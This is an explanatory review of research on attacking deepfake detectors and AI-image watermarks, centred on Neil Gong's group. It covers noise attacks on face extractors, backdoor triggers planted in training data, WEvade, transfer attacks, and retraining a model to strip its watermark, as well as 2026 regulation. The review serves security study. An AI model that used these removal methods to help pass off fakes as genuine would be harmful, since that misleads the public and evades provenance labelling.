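# Neil Zhenqiang Gong's studies of the security of deepfake and AI-generated image detection

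## Detecting AI-generated images and attacking the detectors

Neil Zhenqiang Gong is a computer security researcher and an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Duke University. Several of his earlier papers, listed on Duke University's *Neil Gong* page, deal with fake accounts on social networks and attacks on recommender systems, where someone is trying to beat an algorithm. Since 2021 he and his students have studied the same kind of problem in software that tells AI-generated images from real ones.

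Cao and Gong (2021) began with deepfakes, by which they meant face images forged with deep learning or conventional computer graphics. In *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, they found that deepfake detectors did very well on ordinary test images but failed in several ways when the tests allowed for an attacker. Over the next two years, text-to-image models let anyone produce a realistic picture of almost anything from a typed description. OpenAI, Google and Meta promised to put watermarks, hidden signals that a detector can find later, into what their models generate.

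Gong's group followed the industry in turning to watermarks. *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023) presents attacks that use varying degrees of access to the detector, and *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents one that needs no access. *AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares watermarks and other detectors on a common set of tests. The group has also worked on certified robustness, a proof that changes to an image below a stated size cannot alter the detector's result.

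### Passive and watermark-based detectors

A detector classifies an image as AI-generated or not. The two families of detectors differ in what they need from whoever made the image.

A passive detector is a classifier that looks for traces left by image generation, so it doesn't need the image to carry a watermark. Its developers train it to separate real images from generated ones, using many examples of each, and hope that it also works on images from other sources. Some passive detectors work on the pixels directly. Others first convert the image into frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across it, because generators can leave patterns there that the eye misses. A few also use a caption, on the assumption that a generated picture closely matches its prompt while a photograph contains many details nobody would have thought to describe. The company Hive sells a passive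 detection service that returns a verdict on each image a customer submits.

A watermark-based detector works only if the company behind the generator has cooperated beforehand. In the common design, the watermark is a short string of bits. An encoder hides the string in the image, and a decoder reads a string out of any image, watermarked or not. The detector then compares the decoded string with the true one and calculates the bitwise accuracy, which is the share of bits that match. For an image with no watermark, this is around 0.5, so about 16 bits of a 32-bit watermark will match by chance. The detector flags an image when its bitwise accuracy is well above 0.5, using a threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

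Anyone with a phone can check whether Google AI made a picture. According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, the user uploads the picture to Gemini, the company's AI assistant, and asks. The app answers by checking for SynthID, Google's own watermark, and by applying its own reasoning to the picture.

A positive result from such a check is informative, but a negative one is much less so, because the image could have come from a generator that adds no watermark or adds a different company's. OpenAI has a similar public tool, which gives no definite conclusion when it finds no signal, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

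Passive detectors can be applied to any image, but the traces they rely on become less common as image models improve. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, an overview of watermarking by researchers mostly outside Gong's group, point out that badly drawn hands used to reveal AI-generated images, but newer models have largely stopped making this mistake. They add that nobody can guarantee a passive detector's false alarm rate in advance, because developers can only measure it on the images they have.

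Developers can add a watermark before, during or after generation. Most text-to-image models start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. Tree-Ring puts a pattern into the starting noise. To check an image, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise and looks for the pattern. Stable Signature, from Meta, adds the watermark during generation, using a model that has been slightly retrained to mark every picture it produces. StegaStamp adds the watermark after generation, using a separate neural network to make faint changes to the finished image's pixels.

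StegaStamp adds its watermark after generation, so it can mark a picture from any source, while the public versions of Tree-Ring and Stable Signature work only with the model Stable Diffusion. But someone running a model on their own computer can skip a step that comes after generation. Users have to switch on Stable Diffusion's own watermark, as Hu and colleagues note, and a person with bad intentions presumably won't.

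### Why test accuracy says little about security

Researchers usually test a detector on unaltered images that they held back from training. The face classifiers in the 2021 study reached accuracies between 0.94 and 0.99 on such images. These accuracies measure performance on typical images from a particular collection, but an attacker has no reason to submit a typical image. The attacker can alter a fake, switch to a different generator or try again, and may need to succeed only once.

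One early method for detecting fake videos relied on the abnormal blinking of people in them. Forgers then produced fakes that blinked normally, and the method stopped working. A high score on the earlier fakes would not have predicted this failure. Cao and Gong call deepfake detection "essentially a security problem, in which an attacker always adapts to defenses", and nearly all of the group's later work starts from this view.

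The attacker's basic tool is the perturbation, a change to an image's pixels. Many perturbations are innocent, such as compressing a photograph, brightening it or blurring its background. A detector that cannot handle these is of little use even when nobody is attacking it. Other perturbations are adversarial, meaning that an attacker computed them to fool a detector. These can be too faint to see, which matters because the attacker still needs a usable image. Researchers therefore report how much an attack changed the image as well as how often it worked.

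Attackers can fool a detector in two ways. In a removal attack, also called evasion, the attacker changes an AI-generated image so that the detector no longer flags it, perhaps to pass off an invented event as news or to claim the picture as their own work. In a forgery attack, the attacker changes a real image so that the detector flags it, which could discredit an embarrassing but genuine photograph. With watermarks, forgery could also falsely attribute an image to a company whose model never made it.

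A successful removal attack raises the false negative rate, which is the share of AI-generated images that the detector misses. Forgery raises the false positive rate, which is the share of real images that the detector wrongly flags. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. On a test set of 1,000 generated and 1,000 real images, a detector has an accuracy of 0.95 whether its only errors are missing 100 generated images or flagging 100 real ones.

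A detector's false positive rate matters a lot on a large platform. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that users of X publish about 3,000 images a second. If all of them were real, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 2.6 million images a day. At 0.01%, a rate that researchers often aim for with watermarks, it would still flag about 26,000.

### What the attacker has access to

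How hard an attack is depends heavily on what the attacker can get hold of. Security researchers distinguish three levels.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the detector itself and can calculate how a change to any pixel will affect its output. Many detectors from academic research are public, so anyone who deploys one unmodified gives attackers this access. A leak or theft would have the same effect. In the version that Jiang and colleagues study, the attacker has the watermark decoder but still doesn't know which string of bits the company is hiding.

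In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images to the detector and see its output. Any public checking tool gives attackers this kind of access. Some tools return only a yes or no. Others also return a score, which makes the attack easier because it shows whether the last change to the image helped, even when the verdict stayed the same.

In the no-box setting, the attacker cannot query the detector. Hu and colleagues have in mind a company that lets only trusted customers use its detector. SynthID was once close to this for most of the public, when Google was testing its checking portal with journalists and media professionals. An attacker without access can try ordinary edits such as compression, or can build imitation detectors, find a perturbation that fools them, and hope that it also fools the real one.

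How much a result proves depends on the attacker's level of access. A company that guards its detector well can reasonably say that a white-box attack is not its most pressing problem, but it can't say the same of a no-box attack, which requires no access to the detector. A detector that has withstood only no-box attacks may have done so because its details were secret, and it could fail if they leaked.

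### Who relies on detection in 2026

Platforms use detection to decide which images to label, and newsrooms use it to check pictures from strangers. AI developers can also use it to keep generated images out of their training data. Over the past year, ordinary people have also gained a way to check images from a search page.

Google introduced SynthID in 2023. By May 2026 it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio to Search* reported 50 million checks by then. That is about one check for every 2,000 watermarked items, so the public has probably never checked the great majority of them.

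OpenAI adopted SynthID the same month for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, and extended it to audio in July. It uses the watermark alongside Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin that follow a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA. These records travel with the file as metadata and can carry far more detail than a watermark, but taking a screenshot is enough to lose them. OpenAI says the watermark is more likely to survive such handling. Meta uses both visible and invisible watermarks across its services, together with C2PA labels, according to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025).

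In 2024, Gong's group compared four watermark-based detectors with public implementations, including Meta's Stable Signature. SynthID was not among them, so any conclusion about it from these experiments is an extrapolation.

Gong's 2024 papers cite a US executive order of October 2023 that favoured watermarking, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The laws that now require large providers to mark AI-generated images come mainly from the European Union, California and China.

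Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission explains in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, and the marks must be "effective, reliable, robust and interoperable". Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must also add labels that people can see without a tool. The Act's definition of a deepfake is much wider than the 2021 study's and includes objects, places and events as well as people. Private individuals acting in a personal capacity don't have to label deepfakes, so the provider's hidden mark may be the only one on a fake they post. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

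The Act does not prescribe a technique. In June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that fills in some of the detail. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), its main requirement for providers is marking in several layers. OpenAI's combination of watermark and metadata fits that requirement.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It covers generative AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that these providers must place a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and give users the option of a visible one. The legislature's summary in *AB 853*, which amended the act, describes the hidden disclosure as "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. According to the Office of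 Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), large platforms will from January 2027 have to let users inspect this information, and some cameras will from 2028 have to record where their pictures came from.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) also requires each provider to offer a free tool for checking whether its system created or altered an image. The tool is useful to journalists and voters, but it also moves attackers from the no-box setting to the black-box one, since someone trying to remove a mark can use it to check whether they have succeeded. A provider might slow attackers down by limiting how many images one account can check, but it can no longer restrict its only detector to trusted customers.

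## The 2021 study of deepfake face detectors

Cao and Gong presented their study at a digital forensics conference in December 2021. They trained their own detectors and tried to fool them by adding noise to the images, using fakes made by a different method, and tampering with the training data.

### How the detectors worked

A deepfake detector of this kind combines a face extractor, which finds the face in an image and cuts it out, with a face classifier, which labels that face real or fake. Developers usually used an existing extractor and focused on the classifier. Cao and Gong used Dlib, a free software package, as the extractor. For the classifier, they took Xception, a neural network built to recognise everyday objects in photographs, and trained it further on real and fake faces.

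The faces came from two public collections of videos. FaceForensics++ contains 1,000 real YouTube videos and four altered versions of each, one per forgery method. Face2Face and NeuralTextures change a person's expression but keep their identity, while FaceSwap and the program DeepFakes replace the face with someone else's. Face2Face and FaceSwap use conventional computer graphics, and the other two use deep learning. The second collection came from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition. It has about 19,000 real clips of paid actors and 100,000 fake ones made by eight methods, with no record of which method produced which clip.

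Cao and Gong built six datasets from these videos, each with roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million faces. Four cover one FaceForensics++ method each, the fifth covers the Facebook videos, and the sixth combines a quarter of each of the other five. They trained one classifier per dataset and tested it on faces from held-out videos. Accuracy ranged from 0.94 for NeuralTextures to 0.99 for FaceSwap and DeepFakes.

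The Facebook classifier reached 0.98, better than the winners of Facebook's competition. Cao and Gong point out that the winners had a harder test, because Facebook judged them on private videos it had processed in undisclosed ways.

### Noise and the face extractor

The simplest attack in the study adds random noise to a deepfake and needs no access to the detector. The noise shifts the red, green and blue values of every pixel by random amounts, and its standard deviation sets their typical size. The attack targets the extractor, because the classifier has no input if Dlib finds no face.

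With a standard deviation of 0.2, Dlib found no face in 62% of the Facebook frames and about 10% of the FaceForensics++ frames. At 0.4, it failed on nearly 100% of the Facebook frames and about 85% of the FaceForensics++ frames. Cao and Gong suspect that Dlib failed less often on FaceForensics++ because the dataset's makers had picked videos with faces that were easy to extract. The true failure rates may be higher, since the study counted any region Dlib returned as a success, even if it wasn't the face.

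Cao and Gong also write that people can hardly notice the noise, even at a standard deviation of 0.4. This is hard to believe. Ordinary pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the paper doesn't state the scale for the noise. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.4 is 102 grey levels. If they are rescaled to run from -1 to 1, as in the study's face images, it is 51. Either way, about a third of the shifts would be larger than one standard deviation.

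A comparison with ImageNet-C, a standard collection of deliberately degraded photographs, also suggests that the noise is visible. The strongest of its five levels of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 on the 0-to-1 scale, according to *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020). *SwordBench* (2026), another benchmark, leaves out the strongest level of degradation because it often obscures the object in the picture. On the more generous reading of the scale, Cao and Gong's 0.4 would fall between the third and fourth levels, which is still easy to see. Viewers might mistake a grainy fake for footage from a poor camera, but they would see the noise, although the paper describes the attack as invisible.

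A detection system could also send images with no detected face to a human reviewer instead of treating them as real. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* when they collected suspected fakes from social media. If Dlib found no face in a video, they looked at it themselves. Human review should work well for identity checks, where every image is supposed to contain a face, but less well on a social network, where huge numbers of innocent pictures contain none.

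Dlib is also only one extractor. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested six others, including products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, on 15 kinds of image damage. On one collection of faces, noise was the hardest kind for every extractor except Google's. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) had also found that noise affected Google's product less than Amazon's or Microsoft's, perhaps because Google cleans up images before looking for faces. So the weakness is common, but a developer can reduce it by choosing an extractor that handles noise better.

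### Fakes made by an unfamiliar method

Developers had usually trained and tested a classifier on fakes from the same methods. Cao and Gong also tested each of their four FaceForensics++ classifiers on fakes from the other three methods, this time assuming that the extractor had worked correctly.

The classifier trained on Face2Face had an accuracy of 0.56 on the NeuralTextures dataset, barely above the 0.55 it would have had by labeling every face real. The test set had about 74,000 real faces and 60,000 fake ones, and the classifier correctly classified 99% of the real faces but only 2% of the fakes.

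The classifiers trained on FaceSwap and DeepFakes did no better, catching at most 5% of the fakes from any other method. Training on several methods didn't help either. A classifier trained on Face2Face alone caught 3% of FaceSwap fakes, and one trained on Face2Face, NeuralTextures and DeepFakes together caught 2%.

An attacker can exploit this without access to the detector by using a generation method that is missing from its training data, as a very recent one probably is.

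The four datasets take their real faces from the same collection of videos, and Cao and Gong suspect that this is why the classifiers passed almost all of them. The high pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how often such a classifier would wrongly flag real faces from other sources.

### Poisoned training data

The last group of attacks happens before the detector is finished. The attacker doesn't need to see or query the detector but must get images into its training data, for example by posing as an ordinary user when a developer gathers faces from social media.

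Cao and Gong tested a crude form of tampering, in which they swapped the real and fake labels on some of the training faces. With 37.5% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by only 0.07, probably because the correct labels still outnumbered the wrong ones. When half the labels were wrong, the detector classified every face as real.

A backdoor attack was far more effective. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training faces and labels them all real, so the classifier learns to associate the trigger with real faces. When 5% of the training faces had the trigger, the classifier classified every fake face with the trigger as real. The trigger did not have this effect on a classifier trained on clean data.

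This training set had about 930,000 faces, so to reach five per cent the attacker would have needed to plant around 47,000. Planting that many would be hard for somebody posting from a few fake accounts, but much easier for a company that supplies the data. *Where the Devil Hides* (2025) considers a dishonest supplier that could plant triggers and sell them to people who want their fakes to pass.

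The attacker in the 2021 study also had to control the labels. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, removed this requirement by altering only real faces and leaving their labels correct. They also found that some newer detectors resist simple triggers. These detectors make their own training fakes by blending real faces, so a trigger planted in a real face also appears in fakes and no longer distinguishes the two. Liang and colleagues designed their trigger to change during blending, which made the attack work on these detectors too.

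### Remedies and limits

Cao and Gong did not test adversarial perturbations on the classifier because others had already shown that they worked. They cite Gandhi and Jain, who used small perturbations to get fake faces past a classifier, and Carlini and Farid, who developed several new attacks. Hussain and colleagues made perturbations that survived image and video compression. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2021) then studied attackers with incomplete knowledge of the classifier.

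The paper discusses several remedies without testing them:

- Adversarial training adds adversarially perturbed images to the training data. It makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images, and a large enough perturbation still gets through.
- Randomized smoothing adds randomness to the input to achieve certified robustness, but only against very small perturbations. It also costs accuracy.
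- An ensemble trains many classifiers and takes a majority vote, so a few poisoned images cannot change the result. It too is less accurate when nobody is attacking.
- Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by searching for one small change that would give every image the same label. It misses a trigger that works only on some faces, such as those with blonde hair.

Cao and Gong also suggest targeting the accounts that spread deepfakes. Software that detects fake and hijacked accounts misses some, but it makes deepfakes harder to spread. This is the only one of these remedies that would help against a deepfake from an unfamiliar generator.

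The study was limited to one extractor and one classifier design, tested separately on still images, without the extra evidence that a video's other frames provide. Its fakes, all altered videos of real people, also date from before text-to-image models became widespread.

### Unfamiliar generators since 2021

Detectors of altered faces now handle unfamiliar fakes much better, at least on research datasets. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) describes a detector trained only on FaceForensics++ that achieved an average AUC of 97.8% on six face-swapping methods it had never seen. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image, so guessing would get 50%. *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an average of 90.6% on five unfamiliar datasets, also after training on FaceForensics++.

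These results are not directly comparable with the 2% in the 2021 study. AUC measures how well a detector ranks images, and one that ranks them well can still miss most fakes if its threshold is badly set. But the detectors must have learned something useful about unfamiliar fakes to rank images this well.

Detectors do worse on faces that people encounter online. Chandra and colleagues gathered images that users had flagged as suspicious in 2024 and kept those with realistic faces. Three freely available detectors had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on their original test data but 0.52 to 0.56 on these images. The best commercial tool was right 82% of the time. It rarely flagged a real image but missed 29% of the fakes. Users tend to submit difficult cases, so the detectors probably do better on a typical fake. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes changes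 to one simple free detector that raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%.

The failure that Cao and Gong described is now clearest with images generated from scratch. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods as released, without retraining, on images from 12 collections that together contain 2.6 million images and cover 291 generators. The best detector averaged 75% accuracy (78% in one of the paper's tables), and the worst averaged 37.5%. Average accuracy was about 79% on generators from 2020 and 2021 but 38% on those from 2024. It was between 18% and 30% on some recent generators, such as Midjourney v7 and Adobe's Firefly v4.

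Several of these researchers give scam.ai email addresses, so they may have a commercial interest in the subject. They call their results a snapshot of mid-2024, although some of the images come from a 2025 generator. But their general finding matches other work, as does their observation that training data often mattered more than the detector's design. On one collection, versions of a detector called AIDE that differed only in their training data scored about 50 percentage points apart.

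An attacker also no longer has to wait for a new generator, because customising an existing large image model takes little effort. Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, found that eight leading detectors generalised poorly to models that users had customised in this way.

Some newer detectors do much better. FOX, from *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), was 99.7% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 95.3% on those from Midjourney v5, though its training data included images from neither generator. But its accuracy was 76.3% on images from OpenAI's more recent GPT-Image-2.

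In the most recent test, *AIGI-26* (November 2026), Ding, Wang and colleagues collected images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026 and used them to test 15 detectors in their published form. Most of the detectors were about 50% accurate. AIDE classified almost all the real images and almost all the fakes as real, as the Face2Face classifier had in 2021.

Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on a small part of the collection, with roughly 240 fakes per generator. AIDE's accuracy rose to 87.1%, and a new detector of their own reached 88.5%. A developer who gets hold of a few hundred images from a new generator can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, at least on images from the same collection. On two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37, their own detector fell to 69.8% and 68.3%, and AIDE did worse:

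| AIDE, by version and test collection | Fakes caught | Real images passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, AIGI-26 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 49.7% |
| Retrained, AIGI-26 | 88.2% | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Retrained, DailyBench | 83.9% | 20.7% | 52.3% |
| Retrained, Treasure-37 | 92.5% | 35.7% | 64.1% |

The retrained AIDE still caught most fakes in the other collections, but it wrongly flagged about four in five of DailyBench's real images as fake. Cao and Gong could not have seen this kind of failure, because their real faces all came from the same videos. A platform that retrained its detector to keep up with new generators would also have to check it on real photographs from many sources.

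## Attacks on watermarks in AI-generated images

In the same year as its deepfake study, Gong's group began to move from passive to proactive detection, which prepares images in advance. *FaceGuard* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2021) hid a watermark in real photographs of a person's face. The watermark was designed to survive compression but not face-swapping, so that a missing watermark exposed a fake. The method achieved accuracies between 97.7% and 99.5% on three collections of faces.

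Unlike FaceGuard, which watermarks real images, the industry watermarks AI-generated ones. This makes the attacker's job easier, because passing off an AI-generated image as real only requires damaging its watermark, while fooling FaceGuard requires reproducing a secret signal in a fake.

### How many bits have to match

In most recent designs, the encoder and decoder are neural networks that developers train together until the decoder reads the hidden bits correctly and the picture still looks the same. During training, developers can also compress or blur the picture before the decoder reads it, so that the decoder learns to handle ordinary processing. HiDDeN, a 2018 design that appears in much of the group's work, follows this pattern.

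The company then has to decide how many matching bits count as a watermark. If it picked its watermark at random, each bit decoded from an unwatermarked image has a one-in-two chance of matching. Suppose the watermark has 30 bits and the company wants a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000. Of the 2^30 possible strings (about 1.07 billion), 31,931 match the watermark in at least 26 places, a share of about 0.00003. If 25 matches were enough, the share would be 0.00016, which is too high. The company should therefore flag an image only if at least 26 bits match.

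Longer watermarks allow a threshold closer to 50%. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a 256-bit watermark needs a threshold of only about 61% for the same false positive rate.

No such calculation exists for passive detectors, which gives watermarks a real advantage. But the calculation averages over all the watermarks the company might have picked, and the company may use a single one for years. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) found that a HiDDeN decoder was biased towards certain bits on ordinary images, so some watermarks could match those images far too often. They corrected for this before using the decoder in Stable Signature, Meta's watermark.

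### Attacks with the decoder or with queries alone

Jiang and colleagues first consider a white-box attacker, who can use the decoder to search for a faint perturbation that makes it output almost any chosen bit string. An obvious choice is the opposite of the decoder's current output. If all 30 bits matched before the attack, none will match afterwards, which is far below the threshold of 26.

Flipping every bit leaves zero matches, but an ordinary photograph has only about a one in a billion chance of having zero matches. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed a two-sided detector, which flags images with suspiciously few or suspiciously many matches. With 30 bits, it would flag an image with 4 or fewer matches, or with 26 or more. The false positive rate doubles to 0.00006, which is still within the limit, and the detector catches every image whose bits have all been flipped if it would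 have caught the original.

The group's better attack, part of a set called WEvade, picks a random string of bits and perturbs the image until the decoder outputs that string. A random string matches about half the bits of any watermark, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true one. The decoder's output for a photograph without a watermark also matches about half the bits, so the number of matches no longer distinguishes the attacked image from a real one.

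Jiang and colleagues proved a lower bound on how often this attack succeeds. The evasion rate is at least the chance that the number of bits in a random string that match the watermark falls between the detector's two limits, after the limits are tightened slightly to allow for bits the attacker failed to set. With 30 bits, a threshold of 0.83 and an allowance of 1%, this is the chance of 6 to 24 matches, or about 0.9997.

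The company could catch more attacked images by moving its limits closer together, but it would wrongly flag about the same share of real images. For example, if it flagged every image with at least 19 or at most 11 matches, it would flag a fifth of the attacked images and a fifth of the real ones.

The measured evasion rates were close to the bound. Ordinary processing with perturbations as small as the attack's never evaded the detector. Fernandez and colleagues also tried a random target against their own watermark and removed it with less damage to the image than other methods caused. They concluded that the decoder should stay private.

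Training the watermark networks to withstand the attack helped a little. The attacker needed larger perturbations, but these were still small and evaded detection just as often. The training also lowered the average bitwise accuracy before any attack to about 0.87, or 26 of 30 bits, which is right at the threshold.

The query-based version of WEvade is for an attacker who can only submit images to the detector and see whether it flags them. The attacker first heavily processes a copy of the watermarked image until the detector no longer flags it, then moves the copy back towards the original in steps, using the detector's answers to keep it unflagged. The attack always evades the detector it queries, so the useful measure is how much damage remains in the final image.

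With 30 queries per image on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the average perturbation was 0.032 of the pixel range, or about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Ordinary processing evaded detection nearly as often only with much larger perturbations, from 0.109 for random noise to 0.439 for changes in brightness and contrast.

These numbers give the largest change to any pixel, which is a harsh measure for a picture that has only been brightened all over. But WEvade also did better on two other measures of image quality.

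Capping checks per account would do little against an attack that needs 30. It would hinder an attacker with thousands of images more, since each image needs its own checks. Jiang and colleagues point out that one image may be enough, giving the example of a fake picture of Elon Musk on a date with the chief executive of General Motors.

The experiments used only 100 test images per dataset, each shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. A 1,024 by 1,024 image has 64 times as many pixels, so the exact perturbation sizes may not apply to images people post online. The main tests also covered only two watermarks, both research designs. Jiang and colleagues did test the watermark that comes with Stable Diffusion, but moderate JPEG compression alone reduced its bitwise accuracy to about 0.5.

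### An attack without access to the detector

Keeping the decoder private and restricting queries would stop both of these attacks, but not the transfer attack by Hu and colleagues. The attacker trains a set of watermark models as stand-ins for the real one, then searches for a single perturbation that changes the output of all the stand-in decoders, hoping that it will change the real decoder's output too.

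Jiang and colleagues had already tried a transfer attack using one stand-in for the target decoder. It worked poorly because two separately trained decoders extracted quite different strings from the same image. Most of the earlier transfer attacks that Hu and colleagues tested for comparison had an evasion rate of 0%.

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images each from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. They varied the real watermark's length and network design while keeping the stand-in watermarking models the same. With 100 stand-ins, over 85% of images evaded detection in the main tests. Longer watermarks were harder to remove. Against the more complex of two network designs, the attack needed 40 stand-ins to reach 85% evasion for a 30-bit watermark and 100 for a 64-bit one, and the average perturbation rose from 0.08 to 0.15.

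In a further test on five watermarking methods, the evasion rate was over 77% for each. This is limited evidence that the attack works on unfamiliar watermarks, because every target was closely related to the stand-in models the attacker used, half of which were HiDDeN models and half StegaStamp models. The five targets were HiDDeN, StegaStamp, a "smoothed" version of each with certified robustness to small perturbations, and Stable Signature, whose decoder is adapted from HiDDeN. The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion's older, hand-designed watermark, which is unrelated to the stand-ins but fragile anyway.

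The perturbations are also much larger than WEvade's. The attack allows changes of up to 0.25 of the pixel range, or about 64 of 255 steps, which could easily be visible in a clear sky. Hu and colleagues argue that the images still look good, because their structural similarity to the originals averaged above 0.92, where 1 means identical.

For comparison, Stable Signature's watermark reduces structural similarity to about 0.89, and Fernandez and colleagues describe the difference as very hard to see, even for a trained eye. However, they also found that the watermark sits mostly in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice it, so a change with the same score could be more visible elsewhere. A person comparing the two versions side by side might well spot the transfer attack's perturbation, but someone scrolling past the altered picture alone probably wouldn't. Some targets also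 required much smaller perturbations. Against the simplest target, an average perturbation of 0.09 was enough for every image to evade detection.

Hu and colleagues say they don't know how well the attack would work on a new kind of watermark unlike any of the stand-ins. They advise companies to develop such watermarks and keep the designs confidential. Secrecy might delay attackers, but outside researchers cannot easily test a secret design, and the EU's requirement that marks be interoperable favours shared designs. Cryptographers usually assume that a design will leak and try to ensure that only a key has to stay secret.

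### Removing the watermark from the model

When a model is freely downloadable, the attacker controls the generator as well as the image. Fernandez and colleagues note that changing one line of code was enough to switch off Stable Diffusion's original watermark. They designed Stable Signature to prevent this by building the watermark into the part of the model that produces the final pixels.

Stable Signature detected 99% of unaltered images at a calculated false positive rate of one in a billion. It detected 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their size.

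Fernandez and colleagues also tested whether further training could remove the watermark. They found that the pictures developed visible flaws before the bitwise accuracy had fallen very far, and took this as a sign of robustness. But *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a more careful version of the same approach could remove the watermark much more effectively. They trained the model to reproduce ordinary, unwatermarked photographs, with extra checks on how the results looked. Over 94% of the 100 test images from the altered models evaded detection, and they still looked much like the originals.

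The attack may not have removed the watermark completely. The average bitwise accuracy was below 66%, but chance would give about 50%. If some of the signal remained, a platform might still detect it by pooling many images from one account, even though no single image would reach the threshold.

Retraining the model to remove its watermark is a more serious attack than altering single images because the attacker has to do it only once. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the white-box version of WEvade needed about 11 minutes for each image. Retraining took 14 minutes in total when the whole model was public, and about six days when the developer had withheld one component. After that, every new picture came out without a detectable watermark, with no further work. WEvade did less damage to image quality, but an attacker could share the retrained model online. Anyone could then download it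 and make unmarked pictures without knowing anything about watermarks, and the developer could not recall the copies.

### Later attacks and the traces they leave

Since 2025, other groups have removed newer watermarks without access to the detector. UnMarker (2025) disturbs the frequency patterns that carry many watermarks. CtrlRegen+ (2025) regenerates the picture from noise while trying to preserve its content. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MarkNull* that UnMarker does not work against watermarks placed in a generator's starting noise, such as Tree-Ring.

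Their own attack uses a public image model to weaken the link between a picture and the noise it started from. It reduced the average bitwise accuracy of nine watermarks to 53%, close to chance. They also report a 100% success rate against Google's SynthID. They needed no inside knowledge of SynthID, so this result is some evidence on the question the transfer attack left open.

Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) found in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* that adding a second watermark can also suppress the first. Bitwise accuracy fell by 25% to 48%. The watermarks that failed included Meta's Pixel Seal, which *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls the state of the art for robustness and invisibility. Two of the eight watermarks were more resistant, and no single added watermark pushed their detection rate below 50%. The attacker needs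 a suitable encoder, but many are free to download.

*Beyond Generation* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's developers say SynthID remains detectable after an image is altered, but it also cites a finding by Han and colleagues that even basic alterations can weaken the watermark. DeepMind's claim concerns common changes such as cropping and compression, so it doesn't directly contradict the removal results. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* similarly distinguishes determined attacks, which can weaken invisible watermarks, from ordinary editing, which usually leaves them readable.

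Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that removal is harder than it looks, because an attacker wants the image to pass as ordinary, and it won't if the removal leaves traces. They trained detectors to recognise the output of six attacks, including UnMarker and CtrlRegen+. At a target false positive rate of 1%, each detector caught at least 99% of the processed images. In a separate test of five attacks, only one of 750 images lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped detection.

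These detectors had an advantage because each was trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect. They are passive detectors, and may perform poorly on unfamiliar attacks, as other passive detectors do on images from unfamiliar generators. None of the six attacks came from Gong's group. A false positive rate of 1% is also a hundred times the rate in the 30-bit example, and far too high for a large platform to act on the results automatically.

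An attacker can also adapt. When Goonatilake and Ateniese perturbed CtrlRegen+ images to fool one of their detectors, 99.97% evaded it, but a newly trained detector separated these images perfectly from clean ones. They also proved that, under idealised assumptions, a remover could leave no trace. It would have to keep the picture's content and replace the fine detail with what an unwatermarked source would have produced.

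## Which detectors hold up best, and what can be guaranteed

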